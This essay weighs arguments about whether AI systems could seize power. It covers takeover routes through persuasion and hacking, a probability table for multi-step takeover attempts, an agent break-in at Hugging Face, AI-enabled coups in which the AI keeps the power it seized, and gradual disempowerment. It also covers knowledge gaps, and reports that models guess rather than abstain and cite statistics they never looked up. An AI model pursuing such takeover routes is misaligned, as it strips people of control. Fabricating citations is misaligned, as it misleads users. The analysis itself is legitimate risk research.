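Some steps in the case depend on abilities that are still hypothetical. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might find a pattern of hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it, though he admits this sounds silly to him. He also imagines a virus that takes over every computer in the world. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks why an agent that could design proteins to order would still depend on the human economy, since it could build its own biology and then its own machines. AI systems now predict protein shapes far better than people do, so part of what he described in 2017 has come true, but no system has gone from there to a self-sustaining industry.

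The case does not depend on all these feats. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares describe routes to takeover that do not require an AI to make scientific breakthroughs without experiments. Some of these routes rely on persuasion and hacking, which AI systems can already do to some extent. But winning an argument or breaking into a network does not show that an AI could keep thousands of followers loyal for years or hold on to the network while its owners try to get it back.

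*The Problem*, which argues that AI poses extreme danger, offers a reason to expect the missing abilities soon. It notes that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them, and it extends the pattern to economic, scientific and military ability. In each of these precedents, a computer could quickly check whether an answer was good, which is not true of most struggles for power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic doubt in his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*. He questioned the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Board games cannot settle this question, because winning them depends only on playing better.

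### Multiplying the obstacles

Ball's argument from combined obstacles is essentially a claim about probability. Suppose a takeover needs n steps, each with an independent chance p of success. One attempt then succeeds with probability s = pⁿ, and at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If there are five steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of success, a single attempt has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding. With twenty attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 per cent.

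Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Assumption | One attempt | Up to twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 60% | 8% | 80% |
| Five independent steps at 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Ten independent steps at 60% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Five steps at 60%, with three independent tries at each | 72% | Over 99% |
| Five steps at 60%; defenders cut each step's chance by a tenth after every failure | 8% | 18% |
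| Five steps at 60%; each failure has a one-in-four chance of ending the campaign | 8% | 25% |
| One ability, which the AI has with 60% probability, decides every step | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the steps are correlated. If money or skill at deception can clear every obstacle, five obstacles protect people no better than one. Repeated attempts don't help the AI either, because an AI that lacks the ability will fail all twenty times. Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they share the same weaknesses, and because a company that catches one copy misbehaving can withdraw them all.

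A long list of steps proves little by itself, since almost any project looks improbable when divided into enough steps. Opening a bottling plant takes dozens of steps, and companies regularly succeed because they can retry the ones that fail. To support his conclusion, Ball would have to show that some steps have no substitute, that even a very capable AI would probably fail at them, and that the failures would alert people who could then act. Supporters of the text-and-networks view would have to show that an AI could make many attempts secretly and with few resources, that the attempts would differ enough that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason, and that the AI would learn from failure faster than its opponents.

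The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents got through several software barriers, which suggests that the chance of success at such steps is no longer small. But people discovered the break-in, so defenders could learn from it. Crystal Geyser's failure was different, because the company could keep trying and its opponents outlasted it.

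## The case that people will hand over the missing knowledge

Ball and his critics argue about an AI that people would try to stop. An AI that a company has installed to do a job is in an easier position, because its owner wants it to succeed. On the handover view, people would give such an AI the knowledge it lacks, so it would not need to discover or steal it. The owner of a closed bottling plant would give an agent the electricity bills, pump specifications and maintenance logs on the first day, along with a login for the ordering system and permission to spend money. The staff would answer its questions as part of their job.

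Private records can reach an AI in two ways. A company can open its files to an agent, which reads whatever the task requires, or a developer can train a model on the files, which affects every copy of the model, whoever uses it. Opening the files is good for passing on local facts, but training is better for teaching how a kind of work usually goes, because models learn general patterns before particular facts, as Zucchet and colleagues found when they trained models on invented biographies.

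Some companies plan to give AI agents wide access to their employees' work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo that he foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. An agent could hardly do most of someone's work without seeing most of the files and messages they use.

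### Learning from staff

People also give knowledge away without any plan. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* cites a 2026 survey in which 48 per cent of employees admitted uploading sensitive company or customer information to AI chatbots. It also reports that Samsung restricted ChatGPT after people in its semiconductor division entered proprietary source code and meeting notes within three weeks of getting access. The survey figure does not show how much people uploaded, or whether any model learned from it. The Samsung case bears more directly on the dispute about TSMC, because a chipmaker's employees disclosed secrets without being tricked or bribed. But source code and meeting notes are documents, so the case is little evidence about the unwritten know-how Ball describes.

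Meta tried to capture some of what its staff had never written down. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Meta needed examples of people using office programs to train agents to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told an internal meeting that AI systems learn by watching highly skilled people perform tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta pauses AI tracking programme after employee backlash over workplace surveillance*.

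The staff objected, and some feared that tools trained on their work would eventually replace them. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition, which also complained about privacy and drained laptop batteries. At first the petition won only limited concessions. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Soon afterwards, Wired reported that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations and performance information. Meta suspended the programme while it investigated, and said it had no sign of improper access.

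Other developers have asked for finished work. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs. The contractors had to supply the original request as well as the document, spreadsheet or code they produced in response, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The request is useful because a finished spreadsheet does not show what the manager had asked for. Outlook Business gives both training and evaluation as the purpose, while El.kz's *OpenAI is asking contractors to upload work from past jobs* (2026) mentions only evaluation, with the human work used as a baseline for judging the models.

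### Buying the records of whole companies

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its internal data with a $10 million bid. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026), citing a summary of the court file, lists about 1.9 billion e-mails from 91,000 accounts, 664 million items from Microsoft Teams, 91 million files and about 30 million lines of code. Other reports put the number of e-mails at about 100 million. Unions and more than 120 members of Congress objected, and Google agreed to stricter privacy terms. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*.

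Smaller deals are common. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales of company data in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Companies still in business sell their data too. The chief executive of the data broker micro1 says that about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale, according to Small (2026) in *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack*. But he has an interest in making the market look busy, and many businesses that sign up may never sell. The research firm Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on data for AI will reach $6.48 billion in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*.

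Many of these records go into simulated workplaces, which developers call reinforcement learning gyms. An agent practises office tasks there, and training reinforces whatever led to good results. The gyms partly solve the problem of simulating a real workplace, which Yudkowsky's comparison with Go left open. E-mails and chat threads can supply the interruptions, unclear requests and changes of plan that an invented office would lack, but they are much less useful for simulating physical equipment such as a pump.

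Little of what such an archive teaches is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, since it no longer matters who at Spirit would swap a shift at short notice. But a model could learn how thousands of people dealt with delays, suppliers and complaints, which would help at any airline. Futurism, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, doubts that failed companies are the best ones to learn from. Their records may still be good for learning routine work, since an airline can handle refunds competently and go bankrupt over fuel prices.

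### What people and records hold back

The Spirit sale excludes some of the most informative material. Google will not get the airline's disciplinary records or the data from its safety programmes, which are obvious places to look for what went wrong and who had noticed. Google can also withdraw from the deal if the privacy cleaning reduces the volume of data by more than 8 per cent. Most provincial bottling plants would be unable to sell their data at all because, according to Small's article, smaller companies rarely produce enough to qualify.

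Law restricts the trade unevenly. The flight attendants' union at Spirit says that American bankruptcy, federal and state law gave workers no privacy protection in the sale and left them dependent on the union to object. Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in Europe, a defunct company cannot sell records it never had the right to sell. Confidentiality law applied to OpenAI's contractors, but they had to decide for themselves which parts of an old employer's files were secret. Lawyers quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* considered this a serious intellectual property risk.

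Even a complete archive would leave gaps, because people writing to colleagues leave out what those colleagues already know. If the same valve has stuck every winter for ten years, an e-mail about it will probably say only "the usual valve". Knowing which valve that is counts as relational knowledge in Collins's sense. An agent working at the plant can ask someone, but a model trained on the e-mails after the plant has closed can't. Screen recordings have similar gaps. They may show an employee cancelling an order but not the phone call that made her do it.

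Workers can also withhold what they know on purpose. A mechanic who expects an agent to replace him can answer every question truthfully and never mention the valve. His employer would find this hard to detect without already knowing about the valve.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want people to use this kind of knowledge to protect their own position. They fear that AI able to do all human work would free powerful people and institutions from depending on everyone else, a danger they call the "intelligence curse". In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025), they describe tacit knowledge as "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance". They use the term for knowledge that is visible to an individual but not to society as a whole, which includes local knowledge. A central AI could gather all of it only through surveillance so complete that people would resist, as they have resisted central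 planners before. Drago and Laine propose instead that each person have an AI trained on their own knowledge and keep what it earns. They planned to build such models themselves.

Their argument works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Only the people at one plant know about its valve, so the owner has to deal with them, but nobody else would pay much for the information. Knowing how a failing bearing sounds is worth money at every plant. But if fifty mechanics can recognise the sound, a developer may need recordings from only a few, and each mechanic has a reason to sell before the others do. A union can prevent that by bargaining for everyone. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, says it will now demand data protection clauses in its contracts with other airlines.

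Training a personal AI on what a mechanic knows also puts some of that knowledge in a file, which is easier to copy than knowledge in his head. The remedy would protect him only if law and security kept the file under his control. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have modelled how codifying knowledge in this way can weaken the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot.

Drago and Laine concede in a footnote that taking over the world does not require running it well, since many governments badly mismanage the territory they rule. People may therefore lose their freedom even if their tacit knowledge keeps them useful.

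### Institutions that need fewer people

The political version of the handover view is more about handing over authority than information. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate influence, although it is harder to notice because it has always been there.

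In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. Governments need them too, because a government that relies on income tax needs educated and productive citizens, and one that rules by force needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. The paper compares a future state funded by taxes on AI profits with today's "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens.

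Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that checks every decision its AI makes would lose business to one that lets its AI choose suppliers and investments, and states would face similar pressure from rivals. This could happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in ability. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use the same resources more profitably.

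The comparison with oil states supports one part of this argument, the link between taxation and political voice. Most of the rest concerns a world in which AI does nearly all the work, which has no precedent. Labour's share of income stayed near 60 per cent through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete with people at almost every mental task. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

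The Spirit sale is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The airline no longer needed its staff, but they still obtained better terms through a court, a union and Congress. People can evidently keep some deliberate influence for a few months after an employer stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that unions and legislatures draw their strength from people the economy still needs. The flight attendants' union, for example, had 55,000 members.

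### Whose power it is

An AI could do all the work of a company or a state without holding power. Power includes getting one's way against resistance, so whether an AI holds power depends on who prevails when its aims and its owner's differ. If the owner of the bottling plant can overrule the agent and replace it, the owner holds the power, however much the agent knows. By this standard, the programmes at Meta and Google would mainly increase those companies' power.

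*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) is about people who gain power through AI. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems designed to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

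Power could then pass from the group to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and could not easily use other people to control it while it did so. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power it had seized. The commenter also concedes that if the AI handed power to the person who ordered the coup, that would be some evidence that AI systems follow instructions.

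Ordinary firms can protect themselves by cancelling an agent's login, although this does not remove anything a model has already learned in training. Doing without the agent also becomes harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms will stop developing human skills in jobs they expect AI to take over. If the plant's owner relies on an agent for ten years and never hires a successor to someone like Weklych, he can still switch the agent off, but he may find nobody who can run the filling lines. He could probably free himself from the first supplier by installing another company's agent, but the knowledge of how to run his plant would still be in software that somebody else controls.

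## Rare facts and uneven coverage of the world

An owner can tell an agent about his own plant. For everything outside it, from the county's politics to the price of bottles, the agent starts with what its model learned from published text. Models learn published facts very unevenly and do worst on long-tail facts, which appear only once or a few times in the training data. A model learns a date much more reliably when thousands of pages repeat it in different words than when it appears in a single obituary.

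### How repetition affects recall

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned only the answer was a poor predictor of accuracy, and when fewer than five documents mentioned both, counting mentions of either one alone did not predict accuracy.

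The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 matching documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Ten matches may therefore include only three or four that answer it.

Two checks count against the idea that rare questions are simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice on the same collection of web pages, the second time after deleting every document that matched a sample of the questions, about 30 per cent of the collection. Accuracy fell a long way on questions that had originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the model had learned the answers from those documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions with few matching documents, because the first model was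 already poor at them.

Larger BLOOM models were more accurate on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, and accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the number of parameters grew by the same factor. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to do as well as people, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The estimate is now dated because it extends a trend among 2022 models far beyond the data, and developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on retrieval, repeats the finding that scaled-up models struggle with rare facts, but it cites Kandpal and colleagues for it and does not test newer models.

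Their result on training data has probably held up better. They compared five well-known text collections and found that a fact covered by many documents in one was usually covered by many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who adds another large scrape of the web will therefore mostly add pages about subjects that are already well covered, such as Dante.

### The birthday argument

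Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect some of these errors. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so learning a million of them does not help a model predict another. Models seldom make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data. They also seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages include it.

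The argument uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone reads through an archive and notes every birthday. If one note in five concerns a person who turned up only once, then roughly one in five of the next birthdays she finds will belong to somebody new. A model that has to give a date for those new people can only guess, and it will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

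The number of facts that appear once is used here only to estimate how many are missing altogether. A model could remember every fact that appears once and still make these errors. If it also forgets some of them, as the BLOOM results suggest, it will make more.

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training data. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 8 per cent with a million examples and at least about 18 per cent with a hundred million. The round figure of 20 per cent therefore applies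 to very large collections.

This result depends on several conditions. The facts must be independent of one another and follow no pattern. The model must be calibrated, meaning that δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text prediction produces this. They also assume that the training data contain no errors, although errors would only make matters worse. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) summarizes it, a calibrated model makes false statements at roughly the rate at which it would encounter facts it has never seen.

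The theorem also assumes that people's questions cover topics in the same proportions as the training data, much of which is about famous people and places. The data contains much less about villages in Niger, so someone who asked only about them could get wrong answers far more than 20 per cent of the time.

### When a model may abstain

A base model that can say "I don't know" still makes these errors, because it learns to abstain roughly as often as the training text does, not whenever it lacks the answer. Later training can teach it to abstain when it is unsure and so avoid the errors, though it is then no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that false answers are inevitable. They put much of the blame on popular tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining and so reward developers whose models guess.

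OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below give the paper's figures in per cent, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 | 100 |
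| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score if each error costs a point | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% | – |

The two models contain about the same amount of knowledge, but the newer one is much more useful to an agent because when it abstains, the agent has a reason to look up the answer.

Stronger models still guess too often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions explaining how much credit a model would get for not answering. Under rules equivalent to gaining one point for each right answer and losing three for each error, all four scored below zero, so fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. Each model scored higher at every level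 of penalty when it answered twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they differed. All four models now have successors, which may be better at abstaining when they would otherwise be wrong.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models on scientists who are easily confused with one another and found that a model can pick the wrong person despite having the knowledge. *RPDR* also notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model asked about a little-known plant called Crystal Springs might therefore give details of Crystal Geyser's plant instead.

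### Which parts of the world models know

If repetition matters this much, models should know least about the places that people write least about. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. They measured error as the gap between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. Estimating a population of 10 million at 7 million, for example, counts as an error of 0.3. The average error was 0.316 for North America and about one and a half times as large for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich. Every model showed the disparity, including four from the Chinese company Alibaba.

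The World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country, so Chad's are about as easy to find as Canada's. The difference presumably lies in how often other pages repeat them. Such gaps are the easiest to close with a search. An average error of 0.316 for the best-covered region also suggests that many of the models were weak. The best models did much better, and all of them are now old.

Wealth is only part of the explanation. *TiEBe* (2025) is a set of questions about notable events around the world, taken from Wikipedia's retrospective pages. *BRoverbs* (2025), a test of Portuguese proverbs, reports that TiEBe has more than 11,000 questions. According to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), models recalled events in the United States much better than events in Brazil or France. France is rich, but people write about its affairs mostly in French.

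The same paper connects these gaps to a 2024 audit of text, video and speech datasets. On average, less than 0.2 per cent of the data came from South America, where about 5 per cent of the world's people live, and the share did not seem to be growing. The figure covers only data from South America, so it excludes what foreigners write about the continent. English, by contrast, makes up all or most of the Pile and C4, two of the large collections that Kandpal and colleagues searched.

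The more recent *ListQA* (October 2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, shows much the same pattern. Models of every family and size tested did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. They did surprisingly well on South America, given how little data it supplies. However, 78 per cent of the questions concern North America, leaving less than a quarter for all the other continents. The questions also come from Wikipedia, which covers only topics that someone considered worth an article.

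Models know the rough geography of the world better than these results might suggest. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave models a place's coordinates, address and the names of its neighbours, and asked them to rate it from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density. They compared the order of the ratings with the true order, using a measure on which 1 means identical. The best scores were 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density. A model could often tell that one district was more crowded than another even if it could not have given the district's population.

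The models also rated places for the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of their people. They gave lower ratings to poorer places, and the correlation between ratings and infant survival reached 0.70. Manvi and colleagues expected an unbiased model to give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse. GPT-4 Turbo was much less biased than Gemini Pro.

Kerche, Zook and Graham reported a similar bias in *The Silicon Gaze* in January 2026. They analysed more than 20 million ChatGPT queries, such as where people are more beautiful and which country is safer, and found that the answers favoured richer, Western regions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). They also compared 91 US cities, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). The model, according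 to Desmarais (2026), was 4o-mini, which was already old. Many of the questions have no factual answer, so the study is mainly evidence of how a model answers when it has no facts to go on.

### What search recovers

Retrieval works very well if the fact is in the collection and the search finds it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts. The models then did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. A simple word-matching search that returned three Wikipedia paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, although it found the right paragraph somewhat less often for them. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen questions that Wikipedia could answer.

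Search is less reliable for local matters. In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker tested models on knowledge of individual American counties. Access to the web improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 per cent but reduced that of the GPT models by 11.4 per cent. A search can return an old page, or a page about the wrong place, such as another of the roughly thirty American counties called Washington. This can make the answer worse if the model relies on that page instead of what it correctly learned in training. Results like these may change quickly, since developers keep improving how models search.

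Some published facts are also out of date. Moayeri and colleagues found signs that some models' World Bank figures fitted an earlier year better than the latest one. A search solves this only if somebody has updated the page, which is more likely for a national statistic than for the opening hours of a rural permit office. Moayeri and colleagues also found models citing the World Bank for figures it had not published, so a citation does not prove that a model looked anything up.

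Other facts are not online. Nobody had published the pumping rate at Mount Shasta, and a search rarely helps with facts that change by the hour or that only people on the spot know. Kalai and colleagues point out that training a model to score well on ordinary tests still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

Languages with few written pages combine these problems. A keyword search in English will not find a page in Wolof unless the query or the page is translated. Current models translate well between major languages, but they learned to do so from text, and there is little text in Wolof. People may also settle a land dispute in a meeting or on local radio, leaving no page to find. OpenAI observes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how reliable its answer is. An agent that knows a little of a language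 may therefore be more likely to make a confident mistake than one that knows none.

Retrieval may also leave regional gaps in accuracy. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), which included agents and models with retrieval, found that every model it examined checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

### Gaps and leverage

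Facts about capital cities, large listed companies, major currencies and the laws of big countries appear repeatedly in text, much of it in English. An AI system would need such facts to earn money, rent computers or lobby a ministry. Models' knowledge therefore has the fewest gaps where financial and political leverage is most concentrated, which is a point in favour of the text-and-networks view.

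Supply is more widely spread. Most of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, in the region where *WorldBench* found errors about one and a half times as large as in North America. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and Asia was one of the two continents on which models did worst in *ListQA*. But an average for a whole continent hides large differences in coverage. Journalists and analysts write about TSMC in English every day, while far fewer people write about a farmers' association that shares a reservoir with a chip factory and might be able to delay the factory's expansion.

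Crystal Geyser's opponents lived in California, where newspapers, public agencies and eventually a court recorded what they wanted, and an agent could have read most of those records. If the plant had been in a district where most people used a language with little written text, an agent might not have learned of the opposition until opponents blocked trucks from reaching the gate.

Bias could make such a surprise more likely. If current models still rate people in poor places as less intelligent, as the models did in tests by Manvi and colleagues, a plan based on their answers might underestimate the people who could block it. The model would not correct this by running a search, because nothing in particular would prompt it to run one.

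These gaps put an AI system at a much greater disadvantage against local people than against other outsiders. A current model could probably answer more questions correctly about a Congolese mining town than an executive in London could. Like the executive, an AI system could pay someone in the town for information. It would then depend on that person's honesty, and the answers would be hardest to check in the places people have written least about.

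## Knowledge of particular times and places

Paying a local informant works for facts that stay true for a while. Hayek was more interested in facts that may be useful for only a day. He used "planning" to mean any decision about how to use resources. Central planning directs a whole economy under one plan, and competition is planning by many separate people. He thought the better system was whichever made fuller use of what people already know.

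### Hayek's argument

Economists had often treated planning as a problem of logic. If we know what resources exist, how people can use them and what everyone wants, we can work out the best allocation mathematically. Hayek accepted this, but objected that nobody ever has all that information. Different people hold incomplete and often contradictory pieces of it.

Hayek conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might give a planner the best scientific knowledge, but he thought knowledge of particular circumstances was different. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers, ships without fixed routes, that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper may know no more about the theory of shipping than anyone else, but he knows that a particular ship leaves on Thursday with space in its hold and that a merchant nearby has goods to send. This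 knowledge is useful only until the ship sails.

Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. Without change, a planner could draw up one plan and keep to it. Even after a factory is built, he wrote, keeping costs down takes much of a manager's energy, and plants with the same equipment can have very different costs. Most of these adjustments don't show up in statistics, because statisticians have to ignore differences in location and quality to add things up. A national total of empty bottles does not help a plant that needs bottles with a certain neck by Monday. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

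But the man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn it from prices. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Most users don't know which happened and don't need to. They use less tin or switch to a substitute, which raises the substitute's price, and the people who already use the substitute adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though only a handful know why it became scarce.

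Hayek acknowledged that the price system works less well when prices are slow to change. It also works only for things that people buy and sell, so Crystal Geyser could not have learned from any price how hard its neighbours would fight.

### What more computing can solve

Hayek's article raises several problems that are easy to confuse, and more computing helps with some much more than others.

One problem is the volume of data. The economist Vilfredo Pareto observed that coordinating even a modest economy by solving equations would require an enormous number of them. Oskar Lange, one of the socialist economists Hayek was answering, later suggested that a computer could solve them in less than half a second, according to the Cosmos Institute. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for Soviet planning, but the authorities balked at the cost, more than a trillion dollars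 in today's money. More computing helps with volume, and large companies already track far more goods than any person could.

People also cannot put some of what they know into words, and computing helps here only if someone has recorded examples to learn from. Polanyi wrote that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now work well. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving involves a narrow range of actions, whereas a bank manager questioning a borrower has to interpret what the borrower means. It adds that whoever assembles the training data decides what to leave out, perhaps the handshake or the pauses. Such omissions weaken any particular dataset, but a bank could film thousands of interviews and train a model on which borrowers later defaulted. The model would not need the manager's experience, as long as it predicted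 defaults as well as she does. The institute's claim that more processing power could never close this gap is therefore stronger than its examples support.

Some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Better analysis of the surveys would not have revealed the demand, since people came to want the product partly because it existed. In *Markets and Machines*, the economist Peter Boettke and his coauthor Giguère make a similar argument about prices. They describe prices as outputs of exchange, so a planner who abolished exchange would have no prices to collect as data. More computing cannot overcome this, but an AI system with money could do what Morita did and put a product on sale.

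People also have reasons to hide what they know. Hayek's shipper would lose his advantage if he published a list of half-empty ships, and suppliers rarely reveal the lowest price they would accept. An AI could estimate a supplier's costs from public records, much as the county estimated the pumping at Mount Shasta. But the supplier may have an AI too, and may change his behaviour once he realises a customer is modelling it. The customer will often learn more by bargaining or making a better offer than by calculating further.

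### When headquarters should take control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI could weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. The model has a headquarters, H, and two local managers, M₁ and M₂, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each café has a physical asset, a₁ or a₂, such as its premises and ovens. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the situations they leave out.

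The parties first agree who will own the assets. Each party k then puts in an amount of effort xₖ at a cost cₖ(xₖ). For example, a manager might spend time learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat, which no contract could specify. Finally, the business produces a surplus V, which the parties divide by the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party gets the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. In this model the managers can cooperate only through headquarters.

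People work harder when doing so increases their own share, which depends partly on what they could earn alone. A manager who falls out with headquarters can keep baking on her own only if she owns her ovens.

Two numbers determine which arrangement works better. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more valuable effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of a manager's extra output that she could still produce without headquarters. Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and only her own café. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, her reward for that effort is:

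- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés' assets
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own

The fractions are shares of the six possible orders of joining. In one order, she joins when only headquarters is there. In three, she joins before headquarters, so she adds what she can produce alone.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the assets. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more in total if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

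λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could produce a fifth as much alone, α is 0.2, and central ownership is better when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. It can also be better when coordination adds less, for example if headquarters' own effort matters a great deal.

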